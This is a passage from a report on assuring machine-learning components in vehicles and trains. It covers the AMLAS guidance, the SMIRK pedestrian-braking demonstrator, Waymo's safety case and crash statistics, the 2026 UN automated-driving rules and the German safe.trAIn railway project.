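At the end of each stage, the team also fills in a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The six completed templates form the safety case for the component. Some boxes require a justification, such as why the chosen test scenarios represent real driving, and these are an obvious place for an assessor to start asking questions.

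Stage 2 turns "identify pedestrians near the crossing" into something a developer can test. In one of the guidance's examples, the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

In stage 3, the team checks the data for gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts road signs into 43 classes. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The data might contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Under AMLAS, such gaps are acceptable if the team identifies them and explains why they don't matter.

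One of the three datasets stays hidden from the developers until stage 5. If they knew which images the testers would use, they could train the network to handle those images correctly without fixing its general weakness.

AMLAS doesn't set limits on errors. The numbers in its examples are only illustrations. One example requires 93% accuracy in detecting people, and another, for a self-driving car, requires 80%.

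### Why York could publish before ISO

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds safety research, paid for the work together with the university. The foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists its grant to York as £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. The grant first supported the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which produced AMLAS, and since 2024 has supported the programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

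With this funding, six researchers at one university could write the guidance without waiting for national bodies to nominate experts or vote. They published the first version in February 2021, seven months before ISO started work on ISO/PAS 8800. They also risked less than a committee, because no company has to conform to AMLAS and the university disclaims responsibility for any loss from using it.

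York asked industry for comments on the draft. The twelve reviewers included Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, Roger Rivett, who had retired from Jaguar Land Rover, and people from the self-driving company Argo AI and the British health service. Simon Burton, who chairs the ISO working group and later became a professor at York, was also a reviewer, so the guidance and the ISO document share at least one important contributor.

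The disadvantage of this speed was that York published AMLAS before validating it. York planned to validate the guidance through case studies in the following months. The first version also contains slips that a longer review might have caught. For instance, the instructions for the last activity of stage 6 have the team complete the verification template again instead of the deployment template.

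### SMIRK: one pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK comes from the third project in the Swedish SMILE series. In 2018, the first project recommended putting "safety cages" around neural networks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the third project, in which the research institute RISE and Lund University worked with four engineering companies for two years. The York researchers gave the team a workshop on AMLAS but did not build the safety case.

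SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object looks like the pedestrians in the training data. A few simple rules then reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

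The team chose a tiny operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

All the images came from Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team used eight human figures and ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. It also used five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, as objects that should not trigger braking. It trained the networks on only three of the figures and one shape, and kept the rest for testing. Engineers from Infotiv, one of the companies, carried out the final tests and had no part in developing the model.

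The safety requirements address two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to kill someone, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Borg and colleagues took the 93% detection requirement from the example in AMLAS, but they checked that it was feasible for SMIRK.

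These are the main results from the independent tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

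(The detection rates look low next to the miss rates because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian.)

The pedestrian network alone produced too many false detections, and the anomaly detector solved that problem by rejecting all the plain shapes. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement.

The fourth requirement is less clear because the list of requirements and the tables of results give different limits. The list requires 99% of the five-image runs to have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, while the tables allow 3%. The measured failure rate of 2.3% meets only the limit in the tables.

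### Who the anomaly detector rejected

The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but the system then missed pedestrians in 2,762 more images. Some trade-off like this may be reasonable, because the driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian more easily than for ghost braking. However, the additional misses are very unevenly distributed.

The final test data contain three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. With the anomaly detector on, the system missed the woman in 13 more images, the boy in 203 more and the road worker in 2,546 more. The detector's training data contained two men and a woman in casual and business clothes, so the detector probably treated the road worker's outfit as an anomaly.

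All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. If the three pedestrian figures appear about equally often within that range, as the scripted scenarios suggest, the system missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of those images. That is above the 7% limit, which Borg and colleagues applied to all pedestrians together. They discuss children as the most difficult group, but that was true before the anomaly detector was added, and mainly because of children more than 80 metres away. Road workers are among the people a car is more likely to meet on a country road.

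Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK also treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for a pedestrian at all. This didn't happen in the system tests, where the car avoided the road worker in all four main scenarios that included him.

### Two collisions in 25 tests

The team chose 25 system tests from 2,430 combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction and the car's speed. Together, the 25 tests cover every pair of values, such as a child with a fast car. The car avoided a collision in 23 of them, and it never braked for a plain shape in the 13 main scenarios designed to provoke ghost braking.

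In one of the collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so the car should have lost most of its speed over that distance. It probably started braking late.

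Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked without delay in all 25 tests, but they measured the delay from the moment the radar reported an imminent collision, so a late radar report would not show up in that figure. It would also lie outside the safety case, which covers only the learned component. This illustrates why Hawkins and colleagues warn against using AMLAS without a safety process for the whole system.

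### What the team found hard

Some of the difficulties came from the simulator. A camera on a real road records trees, signs and animals without anyone planning it, and the network learns that these are not pedestrians, but a simulator shows only what someone has scripted. The team had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell pedestrians from plain shapes, and Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data. The radar was also simplified, with one kind of signal for all pedestrians and another for all plain shapes, so a more realistic radar might have changed the results.

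The team needed several attempts to develop the anomaly detector. Like the monitor that Valeo tested in KI Absicherung, it is an autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs badly. When the team gave it the whole image, the background affected the result more than the object did. It worked better on just the part of the image around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. It was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects less than 10 metres away.

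The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what counts as an error. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover together. If the network finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the detection counts as a "false positive", although braking would be the right reaction. Newcomers found this confusing, and Borg and colleagues recommend training staff on it.

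### What an open safety case is worth

The companies in the project were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Borg and colleagues write that legal discussions can completely stall a research project. They largely removed the record of which partner contributed what, and added a warning against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The companies were this cautious about a simulated car on an empty road, so it isn't surprising that companies rarely publish the safety case for a real one. Publishing it would also show competitors how the product works and give a claimant's lawyer a list of its known weaknesses.

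An engineer who wants to see a finished safety case for a learned component therefore has few examples to study. AMLAS specifies 34 documents, datasets and other items, and SMIRK provides an example of each. SMIRK is useful for teaching, and for researchers who want to try a new method on a complete system. Outsiders can also check the work. They can see the conflicting limits and the results for the road worker only because Borg and colleagues published their requirements and detailed counts.

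Keeping the demonstrator open requires long-term storage and maintenance. The dataset takes up 185 gigabytes, and none of the partners volunteered to store it for the long term. After lengthy negotiations, AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, agreed to host it. RISE maintains the code, but research funding usually ends with the project.

The example is also much simpler than any product. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real cars, but say the work on data and deployment would change the most. Carmakers most need help with those two stages.

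### Who uses AMLAS

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* says that industries worldwide have used the guidance and that new standards refer to it, but does not name the standards. It links to three worked examples: a satellite system for detecting wildfires, an AI that advises doctors on treating sepsis, and SMIRK. Craft Prospect, a space company, applied AMLAS to a simulated wildfire mission and says it now uses the guidance in work on other space technology. This is the clearest account of a company continuing to use AMLAS after a first trial, though it doesn't mention a finished product.

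Gauerhof, the Bosch engineer, told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in an interview that her team can use AMLAS more modestly, as a "sanity check" on its own argument. She added that usually only the people who wrote a custom safety case understand it well, so a shared structure makes discussion easier. Silicon Republic names NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and the consultancy Human Factors Everywhere as users. But Gauerhof had reviewed the draft of AMLAS, as had people from NHS Digital and Human Factors Everywhere. Many of the known users therefore already had contact with York, which fits the finding that methods spread through people.

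York has also had some influence on regulators. Nick Hall of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that he would probably have reached similar views without the York programme, but that it had helped him get there faster. The regulator was developing a policy on autonomous systems at the time. His account is believable evidence that the programme as a whole had influence, but not that AMLAS in particular did.

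The most recent partnership is with Keysight, an American maker of electronic test equipment. Awan (2026) reported in September, in *Keysight and University of York partner on AI safety validation for SDVs*, that the two would work together on AI in "software-defined vehicles", cars whose functions depend largely on software. Keysight says the aim is to develop practical ways to test AI systems and produce evidence that they are safe. This may become an important channel, because a company that sells test equipment could bring a method to many carmakers at once. So far it is an agreement to do research, and there is no public record of a product on sale whose safety case follows AMLAS.

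### Criticisms and later work

Chen and colleagues, who propose a competing way of structuring safety cases, criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully dealing with systems that learn or adapt while in use. Hawkins and colleagues largely concede this in the guidance. They require the system to monitor its model and the assumptions behind it, and the team to repeat stage 6 after each update. But they refer readers to other guidance for the argument that the component stays safe in operation.

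Chen and colleagues also object that the evidence is expensive to produce and that most of the work is manual. York offers a prototype tool for the diagramming program Microsoft Visio. The tool guides users through the activities and assembles the safety case as they go, but the available version dates from May 2022. A prototype that old is not much help to an engineer who has to update a safety case after every retraining.

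Stage 2 of AMLAS requires a network to be robust but does not specify how to find all the conditions it must withstand. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues at York (2025), including Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, point out this gap in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They propose listing everything that can degrade a camera image, such as a scratched lens, vibration or low light, in five groups, and writing a requirement for each possible combination within a group.

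This gives 252 combinations, which a team could manage. But a scratched lens may be harmless by day and dangerous at dusk, and the scratch and the dusk light belong to different groups. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave finding the most critical ones to future work and have not yet tested the method on a network.

AMLAS is also meant for any industry and does not show carmakers which of its outputs would satisfy which clause of ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. Borg and colleagues found this manageable. They used ISO 21448, then still a draft, for the whole system and AMLAS for the learned component, and the two fitted together well. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added its own clauses on requirements, data, testing and operation, which overlap with stages 2, 3, 5 and 6 of AMLAS. A carmaker that has to satisfy ISO/PAS 8800 anyway may see little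 reason to follow AMLAS as well, unless someone shows that the AMLAS templates save work.

The University of York may be moving in that direction. In a newer project under Burton, a team there is examining what changes when a safety case has to cover broad driving functions instead of a narrow component such as an object classifier. The team plans a safety case for an automated driving system that is compatible with current car standards.

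AMLAS has reached stage 3 because it is written guidance that engineers at companies such as Bosch consult, although no standards body backs it. SMIRK's anomaly detector and its safety case have reached stage 2, a demonstration with industry, but only in a simulator.

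## Driverless cars: from company safety cases to the 2026 UN regulation

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, uses a safety case to decide whether its cars may carry paying passengers without a human driver. Under a United Nations regulation that may take effect in early 2027, authorities in many countries could refuse to approve a driverless car that lacks a safety case.

### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

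The safety case comes from British nuclear power. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Britain began licensing nuclear sites, and operators had to convince inspectors that their plants were safe. The offshore oil industry followed after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and this became law in 1992. No regulator can write a rule for every hazard on every platform, and a company that only has to follow rules has little reason to look for hazards the rules leave out.

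A safety case can also be worthless if the people preparing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed shortly before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

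UL 4600, published by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, brought the method to driverless vehicles. Its main author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had also co-founded a safety company. UL 4600 requires a company to write a safety case and lists many things the case has to consider, from sensor faults to maintenance. It does not set a limit on crashes or prescribe a particular road test.

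Waymo's own safety researchers published the company's approach to the safety case in 2023. According to Waymo, the safety case's main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down into possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and checks every new software release against those criteria before using it without a driver. The checks cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and fleet operations. Waymo has published the method but not the full safety case with its evidence, so outsiders can judge the method only by its results on the road.

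### Why test driving cannot carry the proof

In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, and its test cars have had no fatal crash. The formula from the background section then requires 3/r miles, where r is the rate per mile:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

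That is the most favourable case. With one fatal crash along the way, the company needs about 435 million miles, or about 580 million with two. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, it needs data from roughly 96 fatal crashes, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. It would also have to keep the software unchanged throughout, because a new version may drive differently.

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so it takes fewer miles to show that a driverless car has fewer of them than human drivers do. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a driverless car does better.

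Legal minimums for testing are far lower. California's new rules require 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car completes those miles without an injury crash, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that its injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the rate for human drivers. A company therefore has to decide on a release before mileage can prove much, and it has to justify that decision in the safety case.

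### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with police records for human-driven cars in the same areas. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of who was at fault.

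| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

(The crash counts in the first three rows follow from the reductions Waymo publishes.)

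The result for injuries is strong and has changed little as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

The size of the reduction depends a lot on the human baseline. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own crash rates there are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rates differ much more, at 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rates to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

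The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on three crashes. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes among the unknown cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. Its mileage is close to the 275 million in the calculation above, but that number applies only to a single, unchanged system with no fatal crashes, and Waymo's total combines the miles of all its software releases. At the fleet's recent rate of about 15 to 17 million miles a month, one release would need about a year and a half to reach 275 million.

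The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, dealt with part of this problem by comparing insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap.

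Outsiders have checked some of this evidence more thoroughly than the rest. Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison, but its methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses crash reports from every driverless operator in the United States. It compares types of crash, not crash rates, and finds the same pattern as Waymo's studies, with intersection and single-vehicle crashes making up a smaller share. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance, in which staff give a car information when the right action is unclear, follows industry best practice, but the audit did not cover the safety case. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that Waymo's data come only from city roads the company has mapped in advance.

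### Recalls for hazards that caused no crash

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

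Nobody was hurt in the 11 incidents and no car collided with anything, so they would not have appeared in the table above even if Waymo had included freeways. But a car driving among road workers is dangerous, and a company can have an excellent crash record despite a hazard like this if it hasn't yet caused a crash.

The other recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for this recall by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

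Waymo's errors around school buses have been harder to fix. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for the bus but drove off too early. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin then reported five more incidents that month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it.

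Waymo apparently accepted software with these problems under its safety case. No safety case promises zero risk, so this doesn't refute the method, and the crash record suggests that Waymo's judgement is generally good. But Waymo said it had fixed a specific fault involving school buses, and the fault seems to have persisted. An outside assessor would want to see the evidence for such a claim.

### What the record cannot say about a single method

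The crash record reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the maps, the neural networks, the remote staff, and driving without speeding or fatigue. It can't show whether the cars have a monitor for unfamiliar images, or how much one contributes.

Waymo could in principle test whether such a monitor helps by switching it off in half the fleet. But the cars have only 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the monitor prevented a tenth of the remaining injury crashes, Waymo would need about 4.5 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than 20 years at its recent pace. As cars get safer, it becomes harder to prove on the road that any one safety method helps, so developers have to rely on simulation, recorded near misses and argument instead.

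One research method is publicly known to be part of Waymo's release decisions. The company's researchers developed NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo compares its software with this model to evaluate how well the software avoids collisions. NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. It is a testing method rather than a component of the car, and it went from research to use within a single company.

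### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems with nearly the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is also meant for countries without it, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The safety case is central to both. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by an American law firm, explains the draft GTR, which has four main demands:

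- A safety management system. The manufacturer needs audited processes for safety from development until the cars leave service.
- A safety case. The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
- Credible tests. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations can be trusted.
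- Monitoring in service. The manufacturer has to watch how the cars perform, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.

The car also has to record data about its automated driving. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but the rules don't define it with a number. For example, they require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer has to argue that this holds often enough.

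Monitoring is the requirement most relevant to the problems with freeways and school buses, because it covers dangerous events that injure nobody. Regulators are still working out what to measure. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on two simple warning signs, the distance to the car ahead and the time left before a collision. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects the UN working papers. Distance was the better sign. It ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. But neither sign would detect a car that drives alone into a closed lane.

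### An argument instead of a driving test

The rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). According to the session reports, Canada, China, the European Union, Britain and the United States welcomed the result, as did OICA, the carmakers' international association. AAMVA, the association of American officials who register vehicles and license drivers, also supported the approach. In a letter to NHTSA, it preferred rules about performance to detailed prescriptions (AAMVA, 2026). The session reports do not show who first proposed the approach.

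OICA said it was satisfied because the result works in two kinds of legal system. An authority in Germany can review a safety case before a car goes on sale, and an American company can write the same kind of safety case to decide for itself whether to sell the car.

There is also a good technical reason to require a safety case rather than rely only on a fixed test. A manufacturer that knows the test can prepare for it, and the authority then learns little about how the car handles other situations, such as road workers in the rain. This is also why AMLAS calls for a dataset that developers can't see. With a safety case, the authority can ask about the road workers and order additional tests.

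School buses provide the best argument for keeping some fixed tests. A car must stay stopped until the bus's lights go off, which is a clear rule that it either follows or breaks. A track test might not have caught every circumstance in which Waymo's cars set off too early, but the regulator could have repeated the same test after the update. The UN rules allow such tests but do not set a common list, so a lenient authority could require very few.

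Leniency matters under Regulation No. 185 because countries under the same treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that only receive an approved car, and Britain explained that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer may therefore need to convince only one authority, and reviewing a safety case takes more expertise than taking a simple measurement.

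### How the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185, which was put to a vote in June, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the text on 30 July, and they have six months to respond. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, which can't be right for Regulation No. 185. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced.

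Each country that wants to use GTR 26 has to adopt it into its own law. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not do this. American vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and "no unreasonable risk" doesn't meet either requirement. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

California has gone further than the federal government. Under rules approved in April 2026, a company that applies for a driverless permit has to give the state's DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the company has to name the standards and methods it used and show how its evidence supports the case, but it doesn't have to hand over all the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The rules also mention AI safety,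 meaning the risks specific to machine learning, but prescribe no standard for it. A company could use ISO/PAS 8800.

China published a mandatory national standard on 4 August 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 systems, where the driver must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their design limits. Like the UN rules, it requires safety processes throughout the product's life and tests in simulation, on closed grounds and on roads. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. China's representative at the UN said that the national rules are based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. The added detail leaves manufacturers less room to interpret the rules.

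### Objections

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the UN rules but said they should not count as the "definitive validation" of the technology. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, argues that only experience on the road can provide that. He also worries that ordinary drivers may not know how to use a vehicle even if it has been proven to drive itself, and that manufacturers could try to blame the driver for a failure of the system.

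Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway share the worry about drivers. In the autumn, they and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments on how a car hands control back to its driver. One would require the car to keep driving safely until the handover is complete, and another would stop any film on the car's screen as soon as the handover begins. Robotaxis largely avoid this problem because they have no driver to hand over to, so Waymo's record is no evidence that privately owned cars will hand over control safely.

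Regulation No. 185 also has gaps. Britain found requirements that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. An authority could therefore require something without knowing how to check it. The UN forum received a long guidance document in November and has set up workshops on how to apply the rules. The TÜV Association, which represents Germany's TÜV companies, shares the workshops' secretariat with OICA, the carmakers' association, so assessors and carmakers will help shape how strictly authorities interpret the regulation.

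The most important gap for learned components concerns cars in which one neural network does all the driving. In October, Japan pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a network's decision or find the cause of an accident, and proposed examining whether these systems need their own requirements. The Netherlands prefers to regulate companies' processes for developing AI, such as how they manage data and model changes. This would avoid special tests for AI and a new approval after every model update. The Dutch proposal is cheaper and would go out of date more slowly, but it has the same weakness as the process certificates for ISO/PAS 8800, since a company with good processes can still train a bad network.

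### A simulation standard from Warwick

The UN rules' demand for credible simulation created an opening for research. Manufacturers are now expected to show how well simulated results hold on real streets, which neither KI Absicherung nor SMIRK could establish. ISO published a method for doing this, ISO/PAS 34506, in time for the first approvals. According to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026), it is the first international scheme for deciding whether a simulator is good enough to support a safety claim.

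The scheme covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how the company uses it. SMIRK's simulator, for example, gave every pedestrian the same kind of radar signal, which may be acceptable for testing the camera network but not for claiming that the radar will detect a child.

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick in England, led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry. This regulator also funded the underlying research, helped write the standard, and took part in drafting the UN rules that make the standard useful. Khastgir's group submitted wording for the UN guidance on safety cases in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Wayve, the British developer of driving networks, contributed to the standard.

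This route was much more direct than KI Absicherung's. The German partners had to find committees that might want their results, while Warwick worked on a problem that regulators already had. The same people were involved in both the research and the regulation, as one would expect from the studies of technology transfer. But the standard is still optional. A manufacturer can use it to support an application under Regulation No. 185, or convince the authority in some other way.

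Waymo uses a safety case for a service on sale, which puts the safety case at stage 5. It is also at stage 4 in California, where the DMV requires a description of it, and Regulation No. 185 would extend stage 4 to many more countries. Waymo says it also uses its NIEON model, which would also put it at stage 5. ISO/PAS 34506 is at stage 3. None of these rules specifies a method for making a neural network safer, so a manufacturer can use any method that its assessor accepts.

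## A driverless regional train: a trial assessment

An assessor's findings on the safety case for a learned component usually stay with the company that ordered the assessment. The German research project safe.trAIn is an exception. Its partners developed an AI system to detect people and large objects on the track ahead of a driverless regional train, and wrote a sample safety case for it. Assessors from the TÜV companies examined the safety case and published reports on their findings.

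Siemens led the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. The 16 partners included the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, the Fraunhofer Society, two universities, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, and three assessors (TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD). The German economics ministry and the European Union funded the work. Each partner accounted for its own costs. Geerkens and Sieberichs report in *safe.trAIn* that Düsseldorf's university of applied sciences, for example, spent about €720,000 on scientific staff.

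### How European railways approve new technology

Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but on closed tracks. A regional train can meet a fallen tree, a landslide or a person walking along the line, and the driver has to watch for these. In TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) writes that the company knows of no detection system that completely takes over this task.

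An EU regulation on a "common safety method" governs significant changes to the railway. The company proposing the change lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. To show this, it can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body then checks the work. The European standard EN 50126 describes the life cycle of a railway system, EN 50129 sets out what a safety case must contain, and EN 50716 covers software development. Safety functions get a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

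The partners compared their system with a human driver. Hinzen's 1993 study at Aachen's technical university put a driver's probability of error at 1%. The partners' own risk analysis arrived at the same figure, so the system may miss at most 1% of the dangerous obstacles it meets. According to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Siemens Mobility, this corresponds to SIL 2. It is the lenient end of that level, which in IEC 61508 covers failure probabilities from 0.1% to 1%. The partners calculated the figure as

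probability of failure = 1 − recall, where recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed).

To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 1% of dangerous obstacles, a team needs about 300 encounters with no misses. A regional train meets such an obstacle less than once a year, so a hundred trains in normal traffic would need more than three years to reach that number. Engineers therefore have to stage the encounters and then argue that they represent real ones.

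They also have to count encounters, because if the system detects a person only in the last few images, the train cannot stop in time. A train braking from 100 km/h at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, while a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 50. The system was supposed to detect obstacles 600 metres ahead.

The partners examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents for guidance. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), the summary of DIN's final report, states that there were no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception. The table of software techniques in EN 50716 marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four integrity levels. According to an annex to the standard, researchers are working hard on how to verify and validate such software, but no generally accepted practice exists yet.

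A company may deviate from a "not recommended" entry in the table if it can justify doing so. But Röhrig points out that a learned component would also fail many of the standard's other requirements, which concern development activities and documents. The company would have to justify those deviations as well.

### From a safety concern to evidence

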